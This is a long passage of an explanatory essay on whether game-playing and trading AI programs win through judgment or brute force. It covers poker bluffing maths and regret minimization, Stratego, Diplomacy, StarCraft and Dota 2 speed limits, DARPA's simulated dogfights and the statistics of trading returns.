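Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built two of these programs at Carnegie Mellon University. Their paper *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* explains the difficulty using a form of Rock-Paper-Scissors in which one player chooses first but keeps the choice secret. Suppose the first player is a program that searches one move ahead, as a chess program would, and assumes that the second player will pick each option a third of the time. Rock, Paper and Scissors then all have a value of 0, so the program might as well play Rock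 every time. But an opponent who notices this will always play Paper, which lowers Rock's value to −1.

In rock-paper-scissors, unlike in chess, the value of a move depends on how often the player makes it. Poker is similar. If a player bets only with the best possible hand, opponents will learn to fold and the bet will earn nothing extra. A program therefore has to work out what it would do with the other hands it could be holding.

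A simple way to search despite hidden cards is to deal them at random many times, search each deal as if every card were face up, and average the results. This leads to an error called strategy fusion. Suppose a face-down card is equally likely to be red or black, and a player can either take 6 chips or guess the colour and win 10 if right. Guessing is worth 5 chips on average. But the search treats the card as face up, so it picks the right colour in every deal and wins 10 each time. It therefore scores guessing at 10 and selects it over the 6 chips.

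*A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani, 2026) tested such a search at the card game Gin Rummy against an "expert" that was a fixed set of rules, not a person. The search won 10% of its games with 10 playouts a move and 26% with 120. The best of the small networks the researchers trained won 34%, and it chose each move in 0.0003 seconds without searching. The search was still improving at 120 playouts, so a longer one might have caught up.

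When the same search could see the opponent's cards, it won 85%, up from 26%. That increase doesn't measure the value of the information alone, because seeing the cards also removes strategy fusion. The extra information also doesn't help every player. Another network, trained with the opponent's cards as an input, did no better than a matching network without them (24.7% against 25.5%). Still, the search's result shows that a comparison can be badly misleading when one side sees more than the other. The search was no better at choosing moves when it could see the cards, but it would have looked far stronger than the expert.

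### What an equilibrium strategy guarantees

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the players alternate seats. Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues call this "perfect defence" in *Student of Games* (2021).

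The usual measure of how far a strategy falls short is its exploitability, the average amount it loses to the opponent best suited to beating it, compared with what an equilibrium strategy would lose. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, always playing Rock has an exploitability of 1. A player who chooses Rock half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each loses to constant Paper by

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.25

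Choosing Rock, Paper and Scissors a third of the time each brings the figure down to 0, but it also wins nothing on average, even against someone who always plays Rock. An equilibrium strategy does better in poker because opponents can make outright mistakes in many ways, and the strategy profits from those mistakes without any need to detect them.

### How often to bluff

Suppose there are 100 chips in the pot and one round of betting left. The bettor has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and can bet 100 chips. The other player has a middling hand that beats only a bluff, and must call or fold.

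If a fraction *q* of the bets are bluffs, a call wins 200 chips (the pot and the bet) with probability *q* and otherwise loses 100. The caller has nothing to gain from either choice when

200*q* − 100(1 − *q*) = 0

which gives *q* = 1/3. One bet in three should be a bluff. If the other player calls with probability *c*, a bluff wins the 100 chips in the pot when the caller folds and loses 100 when the caller doesn't. The bettor has nothing to gain from bluffing more or less often when

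100(1 − *c*) − 100*c* = 0

so the caller should call half the time.

At these frequencies neither player can be outguessed. Suppose the bettor makes three bets, two with the unbeatable hand and one with a worthless hand. The bettor wins 100 chips each time if the opponent always folds, or wins 200 twice and loses 100 once if the opponent always calls. The total is 300 chips either way, and any mixture of calling and folding averages the same.

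A player following this recipe doesn't need nerve or any idea of what the opponent is like, so some people would deny that it is really bluffing. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) uses words like "bluffing" and "deception" about its program only because a human observer would naturally describe the play that way. Guinness reports in *Here's how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego* that the researchers recognise that such words may refer to mental states the program can't have.

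Whether a bluff is a good decision doesn't depend on that. Bluffing well in this small game requires only algebra, which hardly counts as judgment. Real poker has far too many situations to do the algebra for each one, so a player has to estimate how often a bet like this one, after this sequence of play, should be a bluff. Estimating that well is judgment in much the same sense as evaluating an unfamiliar chess position, unless the player needs an enormous calculation at the table to do it.

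### Counterfactual regret minimization

Most strong poker programs have found these frequencies by a form of self-play called counterfactual regret minimization. It keeps a running total, called regret, for every action in every situation:

1. At first the program chooses among its actions at random, with equal probabilities.
2. It plays a hand against itself, with one side as the learner.
3. At each of the learner's decisions, it works out what every available action would have earned. It can do this because it knows both sides' strategies.
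4. It subtracts the average earnings of its current mixture of actions from the earnings of each action, and adds the difference to that action's regret.
5. The next time it meets the situation, it chooses actions in proportion to their regrets and ignores any action whose regret is negative.
6. The two sides swap roles and the process repeats, millions of times or more.

Suppose folding would have earned 0, calling 30 and raising −60. With equal probabilities the average is −10, so the regrets are +10, +40 and −50. Next time the program folds with probability 10/50, or 20%, calls with probability 80% and never raises. The opponent has also changed its play, so the same actions would now earn 0, −20 and +40. The new mixture averages −16, which adds 16, −4 and 56 to the regrets and brings them to 26, 36 and 6. The program will now fold 38% of the time, call 53% and raise 9%.

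The mixture may keep swinging from one round to the next, but in two-player games the average of all the mixtures approaches an equilibrium. The error after *T* rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*T*. The program starts to bluff without being instructed to, because its simulated opponents fold too often to its bets and it accumulates regret for not betting its weak hands.

### Libratus and Pluribus

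Brown and Sandholm (2017) used this method for Libratus, which played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. That game has about 10^161 decision points, so they first solved a simplified version that treated similar hands and bet sizes as identical. Libratus followed the resulting strategy, which they call the blueprint, in the early rounds of betting and computed a more detailed strategy for the later rounds as it played. In January 2017 it played four leading specialists over 20 days.

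In 2019, Pluribus played the more popular six-player game. In one experiment it played five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13 who had each won more than a million dollars at poker. In another, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played alone against five copies of Pluribus. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Elias holds the record for most World Poker Tour titles and Ferguson has won six World Series of Poker events.

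The results below are in thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. The figures after ± are standard errors.

| Match | Hands | Program's average win | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus against four specialists | 120,000 | 147 | 0.0002 |
| Pluribus against five professionals | 10,000 | 48 ± 25 | 0.028 |
| Five copies of Pluribus against Elias | 5,000 | 40 ± 22 | 0.033 |
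| Five copies of Pluribus against Ferguson | 5,000 | 25 ± 20 | 0.107 |

The p-value is the probability that a program with no real advantage would do at least this well. Libratus won nearly 15 big blinds per hundred hands and beat each of the four specialists, which leaves little doubt that its advantage was real. The evidence for Pluribus is weaker. Its result in the main match passed the usual threshold of 0.05, but a two-sided 95% interval would run from about −1 to 97, even after a statistical correction that removes much of the luck. The result against Ferguson alone could easily be chance, although Elias and Ferguson together lost by 32 ± 15.

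Testing the blueprint alone helps show how much Libratus gained from computation during play. The blueprint roughly tied with the best earlier program, losing by 8 ± 15 (± gives 95% intervals), while the full system easily beat the same program, by 63 ± 28. Nobody tested the blueprint alone against the specialists, but it apparently played no better than that earlier program.

This computation is a search, though it avoids the Rock-Paper-Scissors mistake. Pluribus works out how it would act with every hand it could be holding, so that its bets don't give its cards away, before acting on the hand it has. Where the search stops, it lets each player choose how to continue instead of assuming one fixed strategy. The four options are the blueprint and three versions of it, one that folds more, one that calls more and one that raises more. An unbalanced plan scores poorly because some opponent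 could switch to a continuation that exploits it.

Pluribus needed little hardware by the standards of game-playing programs. Its blueprint took eight days to compute on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent. During play it ran on two processors, while AlphaGo used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips against Lee Sedol. It took about 20 seconds a hand, roughly half as long as professionals do. But a program can still use brute force on so little hardware. No person could balance a bet across all 1,326 possible starting hands in 20 seconds, and much of the programs' advantage in poker probably comes from that kind of exactness.

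### Stratego with and without search

Stratego has far more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the enemy flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until the piece fights. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, so a program can't work through them all as Pluribus does with poker hands.

Perolat and colleagues built DeepNash, which plays Stratego without any search. It learned by self-play, with rewards adjusted to steer it towards an equilibrium instead of letting it cycle between strategies. In 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, an online games site, and reached third place in its rankings. In one game it used a Scout, one of the weakest pieces, to chase an enemy 8 as if the Scout were the powerful 10. The opponent tried to take the Scout with the Spy, the one piece that can capture a 10 by attacking it,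 and lost the Spy.

DeepNash's ranking overstated how close it was to the best human players. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) that most strong players had left Gravon by then, and that DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who played it won. Sokota and colleagues have an interest in the comparison because they built a rival program, Ataraxos. They asked DeepMind for a match, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

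Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom a fellow player calls the best ever. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew the program wouldn't adapt to him. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

Before each move, Ataraxos uses a network to guess the opponent's hidden pieces, samples many possible arrangements, and plays each candidate move forward 40 half-moves. It then adjusts its original move probabilities slightly towards the moves that did well. This search took 1.26 seconds on average. It raised the rating from 2095 to 2218, which means the version with search would be expected to score 67% against the version without it. When the researchers removed the restraint that kept the search close to the network's choices, the rating fell to 1733, far below the network alone.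 The unrestrained search had found moves that worked only against the network's peculiarities.

The 85% score against Niemeijer (counting draws as half) corresponds to a lead of about 300 rating points, and search adds only 123 points to the program's rating. The network alone might therefore score more than 70% against him. This is a rough guess from 20 games, and ratings are less reliable in Stratego because players have to randomise so much.

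There is direct evidence from Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces a side. The network for that game played three top-ranked people without search:

| Opponent's world ranking | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Niemeijer) | 26 | 21 | 3 |
| 3 | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| 4 | 29 | 17 | 4 |

Niemeijer's series could have been decided by luck, since a given player would win at least 26 of 47 decisive games against an equal opponent about 28% of the time. But between equal players, a total of 91 wins and 50 losses would happen less than once in a thousand tries if the games were independent. With search, the program then beat Niemeijer 31–14 with 5 draws, even though he had 50 earlier games from which to study its style.

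No searchless network in chess or Go has matched this result against the best people, so Barrage is better evidence of machine judgment than either game. One possible reason is that calculating a long line of moves helps less when it depends on hidden pieces, so a good sense of which risks are worth taking matters more. A network can learn that sense, but only from far more play than a person could manage. The network for full Stratego learned from about 160 million games, which is far fewer than DeepNash's 5.5 billion but would still take a person playing ten games a day more than 40,000 years.

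Search can also be a program's main source of strength in games with hidden information, if it properly accounts for what is hidden. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) presents Obscuro, a program that searches this way, as the first to surpass people at Fog of War chess, where each player sees only part of the board.

### Playing safe and reading a particular opponent

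None of these results shows that a program can read people. Pluribus uses the same strategy against everyone. Libratus tracked the bet sizes its opponents favoured, but mainly to decide which gaps in its blueprint to fill overnight, and the repairs would have worked against anybody. Ataraxos guesses at hidden pieces, but it learned to do so from games against itself, so it infers what a player like Ataraxos would have, whoever the opponent is.

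The cost of this approach is easy to see in the bluffing example. Suppose a timid opponent folds to 70% of bets instead of half. Each bluff now earns

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40 chips

on average, so the best reply is to bluff with every worthless hand. A player who sticks to one bluff in three gets nothing extra from the opponent's timidity. But a player who starts bluffing all the time is relying on the opponent not to notice. If the timid player begins to call every bet, each bluff loses 100.

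Brown and Sandholm accepted this drawback in 2019 because methods for exploiting opponents then needed too many hands to compete with people outside small games. A good human player could therefore still be better than Pluribus at exploiting opponents' habits. An experienced professional can sometimes spot a timid opponent within an evening and adjust. A professional who does this better than Pluribus might win more than it does at a table of weak players, while still losing to it directly. Matches against experts can't settle the question, because experts have few habits to exploit.

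The safety of the programs is also less certain than the theory suggests. The guarantee covers only exact equilibria in two-player games, and these programs compute approximations. With more players, the guarantee can fail. In Brown and Sandholm's example, several lemonade sellers each choose a place on a ring and want to be as far apart as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but if each seller follows a different equilibrium, they may end up side by side. The case for Pluribus therefore rests on its results rather than a theorem. Niemeijer failed to find a reliable weakness in Ataraxos in 20 games, but KataGo also looked unbeatable until researchers trained a program to attack it.

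### Diplomacy and language models

Diplomacy players can hardly ignore one another. Seven players negotiate in private, promise each other support, and then write their orders in secret. Anyone can break a promise, and a player who can't find allies will usually lose. Kelidari and colleagues describe how Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, reached human-level play by combining a language model with planning and self-play. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

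A later study, *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), found that Cicero's wins owed more to its tactics on the board than to its messages, though it had seemed to win by persuasion. Across two dozen games with people, it consistently outplayed them but was weak at persuading and deceiving them. Because its tactics relied on planning ahead, Cicero's record is weaker evidence of skill in judging people than it first appeared, though it did need some idea of what the other players would do.

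General-purpose language models can negotiate and play cards without special training, but a good result from one is hard to interpret. Kelidari and colleagues tried language models as opponents for their Gin Rummy agents. When prompted to reason step by step, a model made legal moves 98.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% with a terse prompt. One model beat their earlier self-play champion by three games to two, but an equally strong player would win a five-game match half the time. The models date from 2024, so the test is weak evidence about current ones.

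Poker needs much longer trials. The standard error of Pluribus's average win was 25 thousandths of a big blind per hand after 10,000 hands, even with most of the luck removed. After 100 hands it would have been about 250 thousandths, five times the average win itself. A language model that finishes a short session ahead of professionals may simply have had good cards.

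## Speed and precision in real-time games and air combat

Poker and Stratego players take turns, so fast reactions don't help. In a real-time video game or a dogfight, both sides act continuously, and a program with an ordinary plan can win by seeing more, reacting sooner or aiming better, even without any search. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five, which plays Dota 2, both take each action directly from a network's output rather than examining possible continuations during play. Either could still win because of its speed.

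### What a fair match has to limit

To equalize speed and information in a real-time game, researchers can limit three things:

- **Reaction time.** The program's actions take effect only after a delay, about as long as a person needs to respond to something new.
- **Action rate.** The program can issue only so many commands in a given period.
- **Field of view.** The program has to move a camera around the map, as a person does, and gets full details only of what is on the screen.

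The period over which the action limit applies matters a lot. Under a limit of 300 actions a minute, a program could use 42 in a crucial five seconds, a rate of about 500 a minute, and still have 258 for the other 55 seconds.

Precision is harder to equalize than speed. Even when the number of commands it may issue is limited, a program that sends coordinates directly to the game doesn't make the misclicks that people sometimes make in a hurry.

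A program that loses its lead under such limits may still have good judgment, because it may have learned a plan that depended on its speed. It is therefore fairer to train the program under the limits than to impose them afterwards.

### AlphaStar's first matches

StarCraft players gather resources, build armies and fight over a mostly hidden map. In December 2018 AlphaStar beat two professionals, TLO (Dario Wünsch) and MaNa (Grzegorz Komincz), 5–0 each. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that the system averaged about 280 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and had an average reaction time of 350 milliseconds. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, not faster clicking.

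Many observers disagreed, because the averages did not show AlphaStar's bursts of very fast play. Five days after announcing the results, DeepMind added a note that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's, and that TLO's average was high partly because he used rapid-fire keys.

Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, measured bursts of actions in five-second blocks. In AlphaStar's second game against the human player MaNa, MaNa peaked at a rate of 615 actions a minute and AlphaStar at 495. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between groups of units without giving them new orders. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game, when most of its actions were precisely timed combat commands.

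In the five games against MaNa, Korzekwa found 14 occasions when AlphaStar averaged more than 400 actions a minute for five seconds of combat. Professionals playing one another mostly peaked at 200 to 350 in combat, and one of them won with a peak of 215. These figures are rough because Korzekwa had to judge by eye which actions belonged to combat. He thought AlphaStar had probably won through speed, but that this was harder to show than many of DeepMind's critics assumed.

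Speed also changes which plans are good. AlphaStar often built many Stalkers, a basic unit that opponents can normally counter with Immortals. Irpan (2019) suggests that AlphaStar overcame this by controlling its Stalkers exceptionally well and winning early, and that the plan may work only with superhuman control. If so, the plan was sensible for AlphaStar, but human players would gain little by copying it. By contrast, the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero learned ideas they could use.

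In these matches AlphaStar could also see every visible part of the map at once. In January 2019 MaNa played a version that had to move a camera, and he won by harassing it until it mismanaged its units. But this version had also trained for only seven days, about as long as the agents that beat TLO. Those agents had lost 94% of their training games against the agents that beat MaNa.

### AlphaStar under tighter limits

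*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version that trained and played under stricter conditions. It used a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. Its actions took effect about 110 milliseconds after it observed the game. It also had to decide in advance when to look next, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could be slow to react to unexpected events.

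The limit is less strict than it sounds, because the game could count one of AlphaStar's actions as up to three. By that count, AlphaStar could reach a rate of 792 actions a minute for five seconds. TLO, who helped set the limits, said AlphaStar's control was excellent but didn't feel superhuman. He was also one of the paper's authors, so his assessment is not independent.

This version played 90 games anonymously on StarCraft's official server, 30 as each of the three races (the sides a player can choose), and won 61. Its ratings put it above 99.8% of ranked players and in the Grandmaster league, which Korzekwa says is reserved for the top 200 players in each region.

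That is still below the best professionals. To check their method, Vinyals and colleagues calculated TLO's rating from his recent games and got 6,334. AlphaStar's ratings were 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, depending on the race it played. Under their formula, the chance of beating an opponent is approximately

Φ((*r* − *r*′)/568)

where *r* and *r*′ are the two ratings and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. AlphaStar would therefore have a 46%, 31% or 19% chance of beating TLO in a game. The earlier version had beaten him 5–0, though he was not playing his usual race. The comparison is approximate, but it suggests that the tighter limits removed AlphaStar's advantage over professionals and left it at the level of a very strong human player.

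The researchers also trained agents under different action limits, for a shorter time and on a single map, and rated them against other programs:

| Action limit, compared with AlphaStar's | Rating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1145 |
| 25% | 1419 |
| 50% | 1536 |
| 100% | 1540 |
| 200% | 1411 |
| No limit | 1392 |

Halving the limit on the agents' action rate made almost no difference, so they were not relying on the full rate allowed. Agents with looser limits did worse, possibly because they spent their training refining their control of units instead of learning varied strategies. This supports the case for judgment, although it doesn't show how a slower AlphaStar would do against professionals. The wider view was a clearer advantage. Agents that had only learned to imitate human games beat the game's built-in opponent 96% of the time when they could see everything visible at once, and 87% when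 they were limited to a camera view.

Human players also exploited AlphaStar's poor decisions. Korzekwa looked at online games in which players believed they had faced AlphaStar, and found that it sometimes blocked its own way out of its base, crowded its army into a dangerous bottleneck, or stuck with a failing plan. Skilled people almost never make such mistakes. AlphaStar made them even though its training included opponents whose only task was to expose its weaknesses. MaNa told DeepMind that he could still spot some of them.

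Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the anonymous games don't measure how vulnerable AlphaStar was to repeated play. Professionals who knew they were playing it might have found a reliable way to beat it, as people did against KataGo.

### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's bases. OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in April 2019. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that OpenAI Five reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, while typical human visual reaction time is about 250 milliseconds. They could not find reliable figures for professional players, who may well be faster.

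The program's view of the game was a larger advantage. It received everything visible to its team 7.5 times a second, whereas people have to click around the map to find the same information. Berner and colleagues did not think this biased the comparison much, but the match could not show whether they were right. The game was also simpler than usual. Players chose from 17 heroes instead of 117 and could not use some items that let a player control several units, and the program bought its items by following handwritten rules.

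Some evidence suggests that OpenAI Five planned well ahead. During training, it learned to value rewards over a horizon of about three minutes. When the researchers lengthened this to between six and twelve minutes, further training made the program stronger. A program that relied only on quick reflexes would gain little from such a long horizon. OpenAI Five was also good at deciding when a badly injured hero should attack, though this judgment is hard to separate from its precise, instant knowledge of every unit's health.

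OpenAI then let the public play against the program for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, but that includes 3,140 wins in games that opponents abandoned. Without those, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%.

Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games, so at least 13 of the wins came from teams that had already beaten the AI. This fits Chollet's account of players finding reliable ways to win. Such a strategy could work against an earlier version, which prioritized large group fights over gathering resources and fell far behind when opponents avoided early fights. The final version had learned to avoid fights and gather resources when it was behind.

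OpenAI Five's reaction time was the same in all these games. The teams that beat it repeatedly probably found plans it handled badly, although a few may have just been very good. The results don't show how it would have done with slower reactions, a camera or the full set of heroes, or in a long series against professionals who had time to prepare.

Elon Musk has proposed a stricter test in a similar game, League of Legends. According to International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker*, xAI's model Grok 5 would play the champion team T1 while viewing a monitor through a camera, and would react and click no faster than a professional. As of April 2026, the match had no date.

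### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In August 2020 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest for programs that flew simulated F-16s in close-range dogfights. A program from Heron Systems, a small company, beat those of seven other companies and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, 5–0. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) attributes the pilot's defeat to aggressive and precise manoeuvres that he could not match.

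The program usually turned straight towards its opponent, fired head-on and veered away at the last moment. Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* calls this unimaginable for human pilots. Sandboxx's *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* reports that Heron aimed more accurately than any other program and often hit its opponent on the first pass.

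Timing is critical in such an attack. Two aircraft flying towards each other, each at 500 miles an hour, get about 110 metres closer in the quarter of a second that a person typically takes to react. The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* points out that the program also had perfect information. Banger had to follow the fight through a virtual-reality headset while flying with a joystick.

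Training rules gave the program another advantage. They forbid human pilots to make close head-on gun attacks, which could easily end in a collision, so Banger had little chance to practise them or learn to counter them. In a simulation, a collision means only a lost round, so the program's head-on attacks are no evidence that it had assessed the danger better than a pilot would.

Banger had watched the earlier rounds and tried to evade the attacks. According to the Center for Public Integrity, he avoided a quick death but never fired a shot. In one round he dived to 13,000 feet, where Heron couldn't get its gun low enough to fire, but within seconds it was behind him again. Regaining that position took good manoeuvring as well as good aim, which is some evidence of judgment, but the program still had his exact position. We can't tell how much of its lead would have remained in rounds that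 banned head-on gun attacks, made its information less certain or limited its aim.

Despite the result, DARPA officials said during the broadcast that AI still had a long way to go before pilots would hand over control (Breaking Defense, *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation*, 2020).

### From simulation to flight

AI programs have since flown real fighters, but those flights provide less evidence of how they compare with human pilots. In 2023 programs began flying the X-62A, a modified F-16, in close-range dogfights. El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI* describes scenarios against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA (2026) says the X-62A flights proved that an AI program could fly a fighter in a dogfight, but gives no score. Copp's *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (2024) reports that in May 2024 an AI-controlled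 F-16 carried the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, at more than 550 miles an hour while pursuing a crewed jet.

New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that, even in real flights, experimental aircraft like the X-62A typically use simulated sensor data, and that the target may exist only as a data file. Real sensor data, by contrast, is often ambiguous and incomplete.

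Tests in April 2026 removed part of this advantage. The X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a real T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Lockheed Martin developed the AI, so the report isn't independent. The intercepts show that the program can get into position to attack using imperfect information, but not whether it would win a fight or whether a pilot would have done better.

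In July 2026 DARPA announced that AI was also flying an F-16 from the ordinary fleet, with a pilot aboard who could take control by flipping a switch. In September, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described mock dogfights within visual range as routine for AI. The next step is combat beyond visual range, where a pilot has to interpret uncertain sensor readings and decide whether to attack before seeing the other aircraft.

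Quick turns and accurate gunfire should matter less at that distance, and they matter even less in simulations of whole campaigns, where commanders have far longer to decide. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who ran DARPA's programme, said many hard questions remained about how well AI would perform in the confusion of modern combat and how far pilots could trust it. A fair comparison would require the same rules and sensor data for human pilots and AI, and limits on the AI's reaction time and aim.

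## Profits in financial markets

Trading firms compete without the limits that would make a dogfight between a pilot and a program fair. A firm can buy faster connections, better data and more computers than its rivals, and its profits don't show which of these advantages produced them. Much of any one year's result is also due to luck.

### Outperformance and where it comes from

A trader outperforms by earning more, after costs, than someone without skill would have earned by taking the same risks. In the simplest version, the return to expect without skill is

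*r* + *β*(*m* − *r*)

where *r* is the return on safe government bills, *m* is the return on the whole stock market, and *β* (beta) measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market. Anything beyond that is alpha. Suppose bills pay 4%, the market returns 10%, and a portfolio with a beta of 1.5 returns 14%. The trader seems to have beaten the market by four points, but the formula gives 4 + 1.5 × 6 = 13%, so the alpha is only 1%. Trading costs of 1.5% would turn it into a loss.

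Researchers usually also subtract the returns a portfolio earned by favouring well-known styles, such as fast-growing companies or recent winners. The choice of stocks can also inflate a trader's results. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested programs on 56 large US companies that would have returned 40.1% in 2020 if held in equal amounts, compared with 17.2% for a fund tracking the S&P 500. The companies were chosen because they are large today, which leaves out those that shrank. Costs matter too, because some patterns are hard to trade on. According to CUHK Business School, the gains from machine-learning stock picking are concentrated in shares that are difficult to arbitrage.

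Alpha can come from five sources:

- speed, which lets a firm act on a price change before others do
- private data, such as a survey that only one fund has bought
- cheap processing of public data, such as reading every company's filings on the day they come out
- luck
- better assessment, meaning a more accurate conclusion from the same information in the same time

Only better assessment counts as judgment here. Speed and cheap processing count as brute force, and a fair test would have to equalize access to private data.

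### High-frequency trading and Medallion

High-frequency trading firms profit mainly from speed. Futures on the S&P 500 trade near Chicago, while funds that track the index trade in New Jersey. When the futures jump, a fund worth $500.05 may still be quoted at $500.00 for the few thousandths of a second before the news arrives. The first firm to buy 1,000 shares at the old price makes $50. Its rivals would have valued the fund the same way if they had seen the futures price in time, so its advantage is speed rather than better judgment. Virtu Financial, a high-frequency trading firm, disclosed before going public that it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days.

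Medallion, a fund that Renaissance Technologies runs mainly for its own employees, is a harder case. Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm, *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), puts its average return at 66% a year before fees between 1988 and 2018. It also quotes Robert Mercer, one of the firm's leaders, as saying that Renaissance was right on 50.75% of its trades. If every trade won or lost one dollar, the average gain would be

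0.5075 − 0.4925 = 0.015 dollars

so a single trade would be little better than a coin toss. But a million independent trades would earn about $15,000, with a standard deviation of only $1,000. A tiny advantage becomes almost certain profit through sheer quantity.

Renaissance's tiny advantage could come from better assessment, cleaner data than anyone else's, or cheaper trading. The firm keeps its methods secret, so outsiders can't tell which.

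### How long it takes to exclude luck

The Sharpe ratio, *S* = *μ*/*σ*, is the usual measure of return relative to risk, where *μ* is the average yearly return above that of government bills and *σ* is the standard deviation of the yearly return. A trader who averages 10% above bills with a standard deviation of 10% has a Sharpe ratio of 1.

After *T* years, the standard error of the average return is *σ*/√*T*. The *t*-statistic, which compares the average with its standard error, is therefore about

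*t* ≈ *μ*/(*σ*/√*T*) = *S*√*T*

Researchers commonly want *t* to be at least 2 before they rule out luck.

| Sharpe ratio | Years to reach *t* = 2 | *t* after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 |

These are typical values. A trader whose true Sharpe ratio is 1 has an even chance of showing a *t* above 2 after four years. The formula also fits real results. Wang calculated 95% intervals for the Sharpe ratios of AI trading programs, each from a single run of about a year. The typical interval was 3.9 wide, and the formula gives 2 × 1.96 = 3.92.

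Borrowing makes short-term returns even more extreme but no more informative. IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* describes Situational Awareness, a fund whose human managers bet on AI companies with borrowed money. It gained 439% in the first half of 2026 and then lost 65% in three months. It was still up about 89% for the year (5.39 × 0.35 ≈ 1.89), but an investor would have judged its managers very differently in June and in October.

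More independent trades, like more years, make it easier to rule out luck. A fund that is right on 50.75% of its trades, Mercer's figure, would reach *t* = 2 after about 18,000 trades, which a fast fund can make in days. An investor who is right 60% of the time is far better at each decision and needs only about 96 decisions, but at ten a year those take nearly ten years. Luck is therefore easier to rule out for traders who rely on speed and quantity than for those who make a few carefully considered bets.

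### A model of human and AI traders

Theory can separate the sources of profit without waiting years for data. Dou, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Trading*, ask when AI would beat people if it had no private information and no power over prices. In their model, traders repeatedly buy and sell one asset, whose true value *v* varies at random from round to round. There are four kinds of trader:

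- Naive humans each receive a private estimate of *v* that contains some error. They use it correctly but learn nothing from the price (economists call such traders "cursed").
- Sophisticated humans also have a private estimate, and they work out from the price what other people probably know.
- AI traders see only the price.
- Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, for example because they need cash.

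Apart from the noise traders, everyone wants the highest profit, which for *x* units bought at price *p* is

(*v* − *p*)*x* − (*γ*/2)*x*²

The second term is a trading cost that rises steeply with the size of the order. The best order is the expected value minus the price, divided by *γ*. If *γ* is 1, someone who expects a value of 5 when the price is 3 should buy 2 units.

Sophisticated humans differ in how far they follow this reasoning. A level-1 trader assumes all other humans are naive, a level-2 trader assumes the other sophisticated humans are at level 1, and so on. A trader with no limit on levels is fully rational.

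The AI traders don't start with any theory of prices. They use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. Each one has a menu of rules for how much to buy at each price, and keeps a score for every rule. After trying a rule it updates the score:

new score = (1 − *α*) × old score + *α* × (profit + an allowance for future profit)

The allowance is the same whichever rule the trader has just used, so it can be ignored here. If a rule with a score of 2 earns a profit of 5 and *α* is 0.1, its new score is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3. The program usually picks rules with high scores but sometimes tries others. *α* shrinks over time, so one lucky trade eventually has little effect on a rule's score.

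Dou and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, all the AI traders end up with the same rule, which is the best possible rule for someone who sees only the price. The table applies their formulas to a simple case in which almost all the humans are naive, and one sophisticated (fully rational) human and one AI trader are too small to move the price. Both *γ* and the standard deviation of *v* are 1. The first two columns are standard deviations.

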